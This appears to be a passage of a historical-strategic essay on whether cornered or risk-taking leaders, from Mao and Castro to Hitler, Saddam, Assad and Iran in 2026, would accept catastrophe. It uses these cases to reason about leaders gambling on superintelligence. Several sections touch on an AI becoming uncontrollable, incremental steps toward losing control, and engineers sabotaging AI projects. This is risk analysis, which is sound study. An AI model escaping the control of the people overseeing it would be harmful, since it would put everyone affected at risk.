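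China, the dictatorship most likely to build leading AI, does not fit neatly into either group. Several of its leaders have stepped down and been left alone, but the party kept Zhao Ziyang, its former general secretary, under house arrest from 1989 until his death in 2005. In 2018 China abolished the presidency's term limit, which removed one regular way for a leader to leave office. In North Korea, Kim Jong Un has no example of a retired ruler to judge by, since his father and grandfather both died in office.

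The way a ruler keeps power can also make losing it more dangerous. Purges remove some rivals but give the survivors a reason to strike first, as Amin's soldiers did, and to show no mercy if they win. A dictator who has held power this way for decades may therefore look secure and rarely provoke a crisis, yet have far more to fear from losing office than a democratic leader about to lose an election.

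## Nuclear-age leaders who said they would accept mass destruction

Leaders who fear losing office may have reason to gamble, but very few have had to decide whether to risk destroying their own country. The closest cases are the nuclear crises of the Cold War. Several leaders of that period said they could accept millions of deaths, and historians can now use archives opened since then to compare their words with their actions.

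### Mao and half of mankind

In November 1957 Mao Zedong spoke in Moscow to delegates from 68 communist and workers' parties. According to a transcript from the Russian archives, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and thought that figure was probably too low. He called the prospect "very scary", but said "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He argued that the other half would live on in a wholly socialist world and that the population would recover within a century. Such remarks helped persuade some American officials in the 1960s that nuclear threats might not deter China.

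But Mao was talking about a war that the West forced on the communist countries, not one that China would start. In the same speech he asked for fifteen years of peace, because he expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States and China to overtake Britain by then. A leader who expects his position to improve has little reason to gamble, even if he is unusually calm about catastrophe. Suppose he values supremacy at 1, waiting at 0.9, and catastrophe at 0. He would then accept at most a 10% risk of catastrophe to gain supremacy. If he values catastrophe at 0.3, because half of mankind survives it, that maximum rises only to about 14%.

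He also had a practical reason to sound unafraid. China had no atomic bomb in 1957 ("we just have grenades", he told the delegates), and a government that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons can still try to weaken a nuclear threat by seeming unafraid of it. He spent much of the speech trying to convince the delegates that they overrated American strength.

The following summer Mao chose to start a crisis, but he kept tight control of it. China prepared to bombard Jinmen, an island near the mainland that his Nationalist enemies held. In a letter of 27 July, Mao (1958) postponed the attack. He admitted that he had often planned in haste and had sometimes miscalculated, and insisted on "fighting no battle we are not sure of winning". The shelling began in August, and the United States, which had prepared to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, sent ships to escort supplies to Jinmen. On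 5 October Mao ordered his batteries not to fire a single shell for two days, even if they saw American escorts or the enemy bombed them.

China's 1969 border war with the Soviet Union is harder to reconcile with caution. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, says that Chinese troops attacked Soviet personnel on the Ussuri river on 2 March. China had nuclear weapons by then, but far fewer than the Soviet Union. The fighting lasted for months, and Soviet leaders began to hint at a nuclear attack.

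Mao came to believe them. CCP Watch (2019), a less authoritative source, says he and his lieutenants feared that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing on 11 September would instead carry out a surprise attack. When nothing happened, they expected the attack on 1 October, then on 20 October. Mao left for Wuhan. According to the centre's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history and returned to negotiations that October.

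Mao's departure from the capital is weak evidence that he wanted to avoid nuclear war, because a leader who intended to fight one would leave too. The negotiations are better evidence. Mao twice provoked a nuclear superpower and both times pulled back when the danger grew, which shows a real appetite for risk but falls far short of a willingness to lose half of mankind.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

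Fidel Castro is a more troubling case because he asked for a nuclear strike in private, from the man who could order it. On the night of 26 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and American forces massing in Florida, he went to the Soviet embassy in Havana and spent hours drafting a letter to Nikita Khrushchev. He expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours and thought air strikes more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons: "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

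The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, asked Castro whether he meant that the Soviets should strike first. According to Alekseev's cable, reproduced in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro did not want to say so directly, but said that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth". He put the chance that they would not attack at only five in a hundred.

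Khrushchev's son recalled that his father called Castro's proposal insane and complained that Castro wanted to drag the Soviets to their deaths with him. Khrushchev was more polite in his 30 October letter to Castro, reprinted in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), where he called the proposal wrong, "even though I understand your reasons". He wrote that a first strike would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first, and added that Communists fought imperialism "not in order to die".

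Blight and Lang argue that Castro was neither mad nor suicidal. He told a conference in 1992 that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. If Cuba was going to be destroyed anyway, it had nothing more to lose from a world war. This is the most extreme form of a cornered leader's position, but it isn't quite gambling for resurrection, because a Soviet strike offered Cuba little hope of survival. On Blight and Lang's reading, Castro preferred a death that also destroyed the United States to a meaningless one. A leader with that preference, which is the literal meaning of "Better dead than Red," would rather see both sides ruined than see the enemy win.

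Castro's despair rested on a false belief, because he did not know that Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy were close to an agreement. After they reached it on 28 October, he agreed to hold his anti-aircraft fire during negotiations, though the terms angered him and he refused inspections. More American threats would only have confirmed what he already believed.

It is unclear whether Castro regretted the letter. In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him whether his advice still seemed logical, and Castro replied that, knowing what he now knew, "it wasn't worth it all". Days later he said Goldberg had misunderstood him. He said he had been speaking ironically about a Russian president who gave military secrets to the Americans, according to *Comments were misinterpreted, Fidel Castro says* (Tamayo, 2010). He did not deny the words, and a Cuba expert who had been in the room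 confirmed them.

His colleague Ernesto "Che" Guevara was blunter. TIME's *Cuba* (1962) quotes him telling a British communist newspaper that December that, if the rockets had stayed, "we would have used them all" against targets including New York, in defence against aggression. The rockets had already gone, so the boast committed him to nothing. An essay he wrote at about the same time, published only after his death, is more revealing. In it he praised the Cubans as a people ready to burn in a nuclear war so that new societies could rise from their ashes.

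### Kennedy's one in three

Kennedy never said he would accept mass destruction, but he may have accepted a higher chance of it than Mao ever did. He put the odds of war in the missile crisis at "between 1 in 3 and even". Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* gives this as his view during the standoff, but in KUNC's *Lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) the Harvard scholar Graham Allison says Kennedy made the estimate afterwards. The figure comes from a 1965 memoir by Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who wrote that Kennedy had later described how the odds seemed to him at the time. It is therefore a recollection, and it flatters a president who had come through safely. It also refers to war, not specifically to nuclear war. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the chance of nuclear war at about one in a hundred.

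Even a much lower figure would be striking given what was at stake. Bernstein notes in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that Kennedy, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. But Kennedy had publicly ruled out such missiles a month earlier, and he thought that doing nothing after that would invite worse trouble. He told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care". His promise had made holding back less attractive, which raised the risk he was willing to take.

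Kennedy then worked to reduce the risk. Like most of his advisers, he at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, attributes Kennedy's change of mind partly to a week of secrecy, which Kennedy secured by pressing newspapers to hold the story. Without public pressure to act, he came to see the danger of an attack and chose a naval blockade. By 27 October his advisers were offering him a choice between attacking and letting the missiles stay. According to The New York Times, he devised an alternative: a public promise not to invade Cuba, a private threat to attack within 24 hours if Khrushchev refused, and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

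Bernstein is less admiring of Kennedy. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, had advised Kennedy to try secret diplomacy before any public confrontation, but nobody in the president's circle seriously pursued the idea or thought much about accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) retells the story of a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, until a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. Even a leader who is cautious about the risks he sees can be running larger ones. Kennedy did not know about the submarine incident, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

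### Putin's warnings

In a documentary broadcast in March 2018, Vladimir Putin asked why anyone would need a world without Russia. That October he said that Russians who died in a nuclear war would go to heaven as martyrs, while their attackers would simply die. Both remarks concerned retaliation for an attack on Russia. Threatening such retaliation is ordinary nuclear deterrence, though few leaders do so as vividly.

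His threats since invading Ukraine have gone further, because he has used them to protect a war of conquest. On 24 February 2022 he warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September, as he prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he was not bluffing. Within two months his army had abandoned the city of Kherson, in one of those regions. Ukrainian troops entered Russia itself in August 2024, and Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Russia loosened its published conditions for nuclear use and fired a new nuclear-capable missile with conventional warheads, but it has not used a nuclear weapon.

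This record does not prove that Putin was bluffing. He may not have needed to carry out his threats, since Western governments sent no troops and delayed some weapons for fear of escalation. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that in the autumn of 2022 the White House saw about an even chance that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon. American officials worried most that Russia would do so if Ukraine surrounded its troops at Kherson. The troops escaped across the river, so nobody learned what Putin would have done if they had been trapped.

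### The profits of seeming mad

A leader who seems willing to die can win concessions from one who is not, as the auction model of brinkmanship predicts. Cautious leaders therefore have a reason to talk like reckless ones. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled Nixon saying that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. Nixon called this his "Madman Theory". In October 1969, he secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that Moscow would notice and press North Vietnam to settle, but it did not.

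Political scientists have since tested whether a reputation for madness helps leaders. Roseanne McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure which leaders had this reputation and compared how they fared in international disputes. The reputation made it harder for leaders to deter challenges. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt them, though it could help under certain conditions. One likely reason for the harm is that opponents see little point in making concessions to someone who may not keep a bargain. Joshua Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found in survey experiments that seeming mad could bring advantages abroad but reduce a leader's support at home.

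These results call for caution because leaders do not acquire such reputations at random. Those whom journalists call mad may already have had weak positions or many enemies. The tests also do not resolve the problem of interpretation, because leaders who believe in the tactic will go on using it even if it usually fails.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such talk should change an observer's mind. Suppose that 10% of leaders are reckless and really would accept mass destruction, while the rest are cautious. Of the reckless leaders, 90% say they would accept it, but so do 30% of the cautious ones, because they hope to gain by it. When a leader says this, the chance that he means it rises from 10% to only 25%. If he then backs down in a dangerous crisis, as 90% of cautious leaders but only 20% of reckless ones would, the chance falls to about 7%, below the original 10%.

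A leader's conduct is better evidence when he does not expect his rival to see it. Nixon kept his alert secret from the public but meant the Soviets to notice it, so it was as much a performance as a speech would have been. Mao's order to stop firing went to his own commanders and forbade any public statement. Kennedy hid the bargain over Turkey from about half of his senior advisers because it would have made him look weak. Mao and Kennedy's caution is more believable because neither was trying to appear cautious.

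By the same standard, Castro's letter is the best evidence that a leader has really been willing to accept mass destruction. He did not write it for American readers, and according to Alekseev he tried to soften the wording. He might have been bluffing to frighten Khrushchev into standing by Cuba, but that seems unlikely given Alekseev's account of how certain Castro was and Castro's own recollections thirty years later.

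### A small sample of survivors

No leader has started a war between nuclear powers that ended in a nuclear exchange. This doesn't show that leaders always draw back, because if one had not, historians might not be around to study the case. Survival is also weak evidence of safety. Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and estimates that the risk of failure is around 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 66 years is about 52%. At 3% a year it is still about 13%, so 66 years without a failure do not rule out a risk that high.

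Hellman therefore studies near misses as well as outcomes. He compares each year to a coin toss, and says that in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge before it landed. Studying near misses yields more information from a small number of crises, but someone has to judge how close each one came to nuclear war. This approach also measures the danger of the whole system, including faulty equipment and frightened submarine crews, rather than any one leader's willingness to take risks.

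The peaceful outcome in 1962 doesn't show how far Castro would have gone, because he never controlled the Soviet missiles and Khrushchev refused his request. If Castro had controlled them, he might have hesitated, as many people do when a decision becomes real, but he might not have. Counting Cuba among the cases where a leader showed restraint would credit Castro with Khrushchev's decision.

### From a launch order to a training run

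Firing a nuclear weapon is a single, unmistakable act, but a leader can gamble on AI in steps that each look much like the last, such as running a larger training run, cutting testing time, or handing more of the research over to the AI. If ten such steps each carry a 3% risk of losing control, together they carry a risk of about 26%. A leader who would refuse a 26% risk might still approve every step, without ever facing a moment like 27 October 1962, when the whole danger was in view.

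The leader may also doubt that an AI could become uncontrollable. Mao was unusually relaxed about nuclear war, but he knew the bombs worked, and in 1969 he changed course once he believed the Soviets might use them. A leader who thinks engineers can always switch an AI off has no such reason to change course.

Kennedy and Khrushchev could also retreat more safely than leaders in an AI race could, and neither could expect to rule the world by firing first. Restraint in nuclear crises is therefore weak evidence of how far fear of the AI itself would hold a leader back. It is better evidence of how far a leader would be held back by fear that rivals will respond with sabotage and war.

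In 1962 the leader most willing to see a nuclear war had to ask Khrushchev to start it, and Khrushchev refused. An ally might have a similar veto over a reckless leader who depended on it for chips or computing power. But a great power that can build superintelligence by itself needs nobody's permission. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside point out that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

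## Whether regimes facing destruction use their worst weapons

Khrushchev could refuse Castro's request because the missiles in Cuba were Soviet. Other regimes have faced defeat or overthrow with terrible weapons of their own, and no ally could veto their use. Their behaviour is the closest thing we have to a historical test of what cornered leaders do when they can cause a catastrophe.

| Regime | What it held | What the leader ordered | What happened | Best explanation |
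|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1945 | Thousands of tons of nerve agents | More gas production, then the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure | No gas attacks in battle; officials blocked much of the demolition, but troops blew up many bridges | Fear of retaliation among officers, and disobedience |
| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical and biological bombs and warheads | Launch if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad | No use against the coalition; sarin against rebels soon afterwards | Fear of retaliation, and a good chance of survival |
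| Iraq, 2003 | No usable stock | No known order | Conventional fighting, then insurgency | Nothing to use |
| Libya, 2011 | About 11 tonnes of mustard agent and some hidden shells | No known order | No use | Few usable weapons of little military value |
| Syria, 2012–2024 | At first over 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents | Probably many attacks on rebel areas | Hundreds of attacks, but none reported in the final days | Victims could not retaliate; at the end the army collapsed and Assad could flee |
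| Iran, since February 2026 | Missiles, drones and highly enriched uranium, but no known nuclear weapon | Strikes on Israel and Gulf states, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | A long war of attrition that continues | No bomb, and other ways to hurt its enemies |

As far as anyone knows, no regime in the table used its worst weapons as a final act of destruction. The reasons vary, and some would not restrain a leader gambling on AI.

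### Germany's nerve gas

German chemists had discovered two nerve agents, Tabun and Sarin, which the Allies did not have. War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?* puts Germany's stock of poisons near the end of the war at about 12,000 tons, enough to kill millions.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg in June 1946 about the argument over using poison gas. In the transcript published by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, he says that three politicians, Joseph Goebbels, Robert Ley and Martin Bormann, wanted gas warfare and that no military leader agreed. He said officers thought the idea insane because Allied bombers controlled the skies and could gas unprotected German cities in return. Hitler ordered gas production to continue, but Speer said he cut off the ingredients in November 1944 and production ended by January.

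The officers had good reason to worry. Churchill was prepared to use chemical weapons if Germany used them first, according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*.

Hitler himself had heard a similar warning in May 1943 from Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben. Ambros recalled the meeting at his own trial, in testimony reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. He told Hitler that for most types of gas, Germany had less than half of what the general staff wanted. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on Tabun. Ambros answered that foreign chemists probably knew of it too, and that other countries could soon make far more.

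He was wrong, since Allied scientists did not know about Tabun, according to HistoryNet. It also reports a theory that Speer brought Ambros to the meeting to help talk Hitler out of using it. If the theory is right, an adviser deterred Hitler with a threat that did not exist. But as defendants, Speer and Ambros each had an obvious interest in saying that he had prevented gas warfare. The court that convicted Ambros did give him some credit for arguing against it.

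Legro (2000) adds more mundane reasons. When the war began, many of the newest agents were not in a form the army could deliver. Germany was then winning without gas, and raw materials later ran short.

None of this fully explains why Hitler didn't use gas against the Allies in 1945, when he had lost the war and cared little what they did to German cities. By then, the shortage of aircraft and fuel probably mattered more, as did the officers' opposition. Another popular explanation is that he hated gas because it had temporarily blinded him in 1918, but this is hard to square with his having millions of people murdered with it.

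### The order to destroy Germany

On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the army and the Gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional leaders, to destroy factories, railways, waterworks and food stores throughout Germany. Speer had just warned him that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks and that the population would need these things to survive.

The best evidence of Hitler's reasoning is a letter Speer sent him ten days later, repeating what Hitler had told him. Hitler had said that if the war was lost, "the nation will also perish", and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence. He had also said that the Germans had proved the weaker people and that those still alive were the inferior ones. Speer had reasons to write with posterity in mind, but he is unlikely to have invented the conversation, since he was writing to Hitler, who had taken part in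 it.

Speer's account, also in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project, shows how officials can frustrate such an order. He had explosives dropped down mine shafts and gave factories machine pistols to defend themselves against demolition squads. An official in the party's headquarters held back orders to evacuate the population. On about 30 March, Speer promised Hitler his loyalty, regained control of the demolition programme and used it to reissue his earlier orders protecting industry. In April, without authority, he issued orders in a general's name to save important railway lines.

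The bridges fared worse, and soldiers went on blowing them up across Germany, Austria and Poland. Speer testified that Hitler had eight officers shot over a failure to destroy one bridge, and announced the executions in an armed forces bulletin as a warning. An officer standing beside a bridge with explosives in place could spare it only by disobeying openly, while an official who controlled supplies and paperwork could delay and mislead.

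Historians have found that Speer exaggerated his role. Factory managers had their own reasons to protect their plants, and the Allied advance left little time to destroy them. Speer's motives also suggest that disobedience has limits. He said he opposed using gas mainly because the world would blame the German people for it after the war. Yet he had used forced labour on a huge scale, and the concentration camps went on killing people until Allied soldiers reached them. The officials who refused to destroy their own country had already helped to destroy others, and they mostly began to disobey when Hitler was losing the power to punish them.

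### Saddam Hussein's two wars

Iraq entered the Gulf War of January 1991 with about 75 missile warheads filled with chemical or biological agents. In a recording from that month, Saddam Hussein told aides to make sure that the weapons were ready, and listed Saudi and Israeli cities as targets. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that investigated his weapons, obtained the recording after the 2003 invasion. Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that commanders had authority to launch the missiles if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad.

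This was a conditional threat of revenge, and the condition was never met. Iraq instead fired missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam in a letter of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to more than 600 oil wells anyway. Saddam may have thought that using gas might bring nuclear retaliation but burning oil wells would not. He may also have thought gas would be of little use against troops with protective suits.

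Saddam Hussein also had a strong reason to hold back, because the coalition wanted to free Kuwait rather than overthrow him. It stopped fighting after six weeks and left him in power.

The greater danger to Saddam Hussein's rule came days later, when rebels took control of most of Iraq's provinces. According to the Iraq Survey Group, his helicopters then dropped sarin bombs on rebels near Karbala, but most of the bombs malfunctioned. Within a few weeks, he had held back from using chemical weapons against an enemy that could destroy him, then used them against rebels who could not retaliate.

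In 2003 the Americans set out to remove Saddam, but he had no chemical weapons ready to use. Iraq had secretly destroyed undeclared weapons in 1991, and UN inspectors supervised the destruction of most of the rest over the next three years. Saddam told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had none left. The war therefore did not settle the argument of 2002–03 about whether he could be deterred.

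Saddam Hussein's behavior in 2003 suggests how badly a cornered leader can misjudge the danger. After interviewing captured officials, researchers for the American military concluded that he had expected the invaders to stop short of Baghdad. He worried more about another uprising, and kept bridges intact so that his troops could reach one. He went into hiding when Baghdad fell, and American soldiers found him that December. A leader who expects to survive, even wrongly, has a reason to save weapons for later.

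### Libya and Syria

Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his chemical and nuclear programmes. When the rebellion against him began in February 2011, Libya still had about 11 tonnes of mustard agent to destroy. The new government later revealed several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard that he had hidden from inspectors. His forces used none of the agent during eight months of war, and no evidence has emerged that he ordered them to.

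Most of the mustard agent was in storage containers, which the army could not fire. Foreign governments were also watching the depot, and NATO was already bombing Gaddafi's forces. The hidden shells were more usable, but mustard would have done little against scattered, mobile fighters and might have brought in foreign ground troops. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October, so nobody can ask him which of these reasons mattered.

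Bashar al-Assad's government said in July 2012 that it would use chemical weapons only against foreign attackers, never against Syrians. Over the following years it used them against Syrians instead. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, and Assad agreed to surrender his arsenal. Foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

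But Assad kept some sarin and turned to chlorine, which is easy to obtain because industry uses it. The Global Public Policy Institute, a German think tank, counted more than 300 chemical attacks during the war and attributed nearly all to the government. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. The 2013 threat of a campaign that might have weakened the regime achieved more than the single strike in 2017.

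Syrian rebels began their offensive on 27 November 2024 and reached Damascus on 8 December, ending Assad's rule. Nobody reported a chemical attack during the offensive, although international inspectors suspected that Syria still had undeclared stocks of chemical weapons. Soldiers were abandoning their posts, and the units that would have prepared and delivered the weapons may have left too. Assad was also able to flee to Russia, where a final massacre would have made him much less welcome.

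### Iran since February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The strike that killed him also wounded his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him. President Donald Trump said openly that he wanted to change the regime.

Iran responded within hours by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies around the Persian Gulf. It then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. Ceasefires in April and June did not last. In late July Iran ended another pause by firing missiles at an American base in Jordan. It has hit oil and gas facilities, airports and embassies, but as far as outsiders know, it has not built or used a nuclear weapon.

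In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, argues that the killings made Iran's leaders more willing to take risks. Bucy thinks the survivors probably see themselves as "dead men walking" and no longer expect caution to protect them. The elder Khamenei had restrained the military hardliners who now surround his son. On this account, attacking a regime's leaders can make a cautious regime feel cornered. But Bucy acknowledges that working out how Iran's leaders make decisions is often "more art than science".

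Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, attribute Iran's conduct to an older plan. Since 2005 the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's most powerful military force, had been preparing a decentralised command that could survive the loss of its leaders. The plan was to hold out while raising the cost of the war by attacking the Gulf states and shipping. Iran could therefore have acted much as it did even if its leaders had become no more willing to take risks.

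The attack in Jordan fits the second account slightly better, because it came when the regime seemed more likely to survive. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that when the war began, bettors on the prediction site Polymarket gave the regime a 55% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027, but by early June they gave it only 13%. The BBC analysis *Why limited war with the US may suit Iran better than peace* (Azimi, 2026) suggests that a long ceasefire would have left Iran under blockade and sanctions while its neighbours went back to exporting oil. It also suggests that Iran may want to avoid all-out war because its air defences are weak and it would struggle to rebuild. If so, its leaders are taking large risks but are still selective about which ones.

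### Fear, hope and disobedience

Fear of retaliation explains the clearest pattern in these cases. Saddam and Assad used gas on people who could not strike back, and Saddam did not use it against an enemy with nuclear weapons. But this fear should weaken as a leader nears the end and has less to lose. In Germany in 1945, it seems to have restrained the officers more than it restrained Hitler.

The hope of survival or exile also restrains leaders, because a final atrocity would ruin their chances of either. Saddam had such hopes in both wars, and so did Assad. Hitler had none, and he was the only leader in the table who ordered the destruction of his own country. This is only one case, but it suggests that demanding unconditional surrender from a leader with terrible weapons is dangerous.

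The evidence that subordinates will refuse is weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from Germany. No one knows whether Iraqi commanders would have launched their warheads if Baghdad had been hit, or whether Libyan gunners would have fired mustard shells, because neither group was tested. In Syria, Brigadier-General Zaher al-Sakat, a chemical weapons officer who defected in 2013, said that his superiors had ordered him to use chemical agents and that he had secretly substituted harmless liquids. But other subordinates carried out chemical attacks for years, so a few refusals may not be enough to prevent such attacks.

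The simplest explanations may account for more of the record than any of these. Iraq had nothing to use in 2003, Libya had little, and Iran has no known nuclear weapon. Chemical weapons also rarely win wars against prepared armies, so a leader who wanted only to survive had little reason to use them.

### The regimes missing from the table

Foreign powers tend to avoid attacking regimes that could do them terrible harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 believing that Iraq had chemical weapons but that American troops could withstand them. NATO bombed Libya after Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme. Nobody has invaded North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons. The cases therefore include few regimes with weapons frightening enough to deter an attack, and none with a nuclear force that could survive a first strike.

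Germany is an exception, since it started its own war, and in Syria the main attackers were rebels with little choice of opponent. But another bias affects all the cases, because historians may not remember a regime as having faced destruction if its worst weapon saved it. Iraq, for example, used chemical weapons extensively against Iran in the 1980s, when it feared defeat, and survived.

Only four of the cases involve a regime with usable chemical weapons at a time of extreme danger: Germany, Iraq in 1991, Libya and Syria. If a third of all such regimes would use their worst weapons as a final act, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of four did so. Even without the biases, this record could not rule out a rate that high.

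### Revenge and rescue

A last-resort weapon mostly offers revenge. Gambling on superintelligence offers rescue, which a leader who wants to live should find more tempting.

Suppose a leader values staying in power at 1, a safe exile at 0.4 and death at 0, and has a 30% chance of reaching exile. Holding back is then worth 0.12. If firing a last-resort weapon would end any chance of exile, the leader will do it only if revenge is worth more than 0.12. But even a leader with no desire for revenge will favor an AI project that would either keep them in power or kill everyone, as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 88%. If foreign governments offer a safer escape that raises the chance of exile to 90%, revenge must be worth more than 0.36, but the leader will still accept up to a 64% risk from the AI. Offers of exile are therefore likely to prevent acts of revenge more reliably than they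 prevent AI gambles.

Germany's rockets are a better historical comparison than its unused gas. Hitler's government spent heavily on the V-2, although Speer thought each rocket cost as much as a fighter aircraft and did little damage for the money. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, he describes visiting about forty divisions and finding that the troops expected a miracle weapon to win the war. He thought many Germans died because of this belief. Hope that a technology will rescue it can keep a regime fighting even when the technology does not work, and a failing government could use the promise of superintelligence in the same way.

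An Iranian attempt to build a nuclear weapon would resemble the AI gamble even more closely. The weapon might protect the regime from further attacks, but building it would take scientists, equipment and time, and enemies would try to stop it. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% typically used in weapons.

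Those strikes and the present war damaged Iran's facilities but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in November 2026 that it would not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) says that the agency does not know exactly where one underground site at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran's security chief has said that no enriched material will leave the country. Sabotaging an AI project could similarly delay it but push the remaining work into secrecy.

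A ruler needs more help to build superintelligence than to fire a missile. Engineers must keep the computers running, test the systems and fix faults, often for months. If 50 of them were essential and each had an independent 2% chance of refusing or quietly sabotaging the work, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64%. A government can replace some people and threaten others, but, as Speer's conduct suggests, someone who controls supplies can do a lot of damage while pretending to cooperate.

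The engineers would first have to recognise the danger. That is harder with an order to train a more powerful model than with an order to blow up a waterworks, because training may look like routine work or the best hope of saving the country. Speer could find allies because almost everyone around him could see that the war was lost. Engineers who disagree about whether an AI is safe lack that shared understanding, and the patriots among them may work harder as the government's position gets worse.

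Lack of time is a stronger obstacle. Assad had eleven days and Saddam had six weeks in 1991, too little time for a programme that would take a year. A regime under slow pressure, like Iran's, has more time, and it would need far fewer engineers if AI had already taken over the research.

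## The claim that rogue-state leaders cannot be deterred

American officials have long worried that no threat of retaliation could stop some foreign leaders from using terrible weapons, even when those leaders weren't already facing destruction. They feared this of Mao's China in the 1960s, Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2002, and later Iran and North Korea. If they were right, the part of MAIM that relies on fear of war would fail against such leaders.

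### The premises

President George W. Bush's administration gave the best-known version of the claim in its 2002 National Security Strategy. The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* contrasts the cautious Soviet leaders of the later Cold War with rulers of rogue states who are "more willing to take risks, gambling with the lives of their people". The Soviets had treated nuclear weapons as a last resort, but rogue states supposedly saw weapons of mass destruction as "weapons of choice" for bullying neighbours and keeping the United States from interfering. Sceptics of deterrence often added that such rulers misread threats because nobody dares to bring them bad news.

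Each premise weakens deterrence in a different way. A ruler who cares little for his people may not mind retaliation that kills them, but he may still mind losing his army, his office or his life. A liking for risk makes uncertain threats less effective, but even the risk-acceptant leader with the 64% threshold would hold back from an act with a 90% chance of ruin. Misreading is harder to overcome, because a threat cannot restrain someone who doesn't believe it. But misreading can also strengthen deterrence, as when Hitler was mistakenly told that the Allies probably had nerve gas.

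Together, the premises suggest that the threat of retaliation would deter these rulers less reliably, and the White House claimed only that. It ruled out traditional deterrence only for terrorists, and the defence analyst Jeffrey Record (2003) drew the same distinction when describing the policy. But the administration used the claim to justify striking first, which required showing that the chance of deterrence failing was high enough to justify a war.

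### China before and after its first bomb

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how his administration looked for ways to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ranged from propaganda and blockades to dropping a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic. He thought it could escalate unless the Soviet Union cooperated, and the Soviets were not interested.

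US officials disagreed about what China would do with a bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reproduces many of their assessments. Analysts at RAND expected Chinese policy to remain "cautious and rational", and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought China's weakness would discourage rash action. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, saw a greater risk that China would escalate a conflict to nuclear war. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. That figure was based on the assumption that China's arsenal would grow rapidly, so it was not evidence that China's leaders were reckless.

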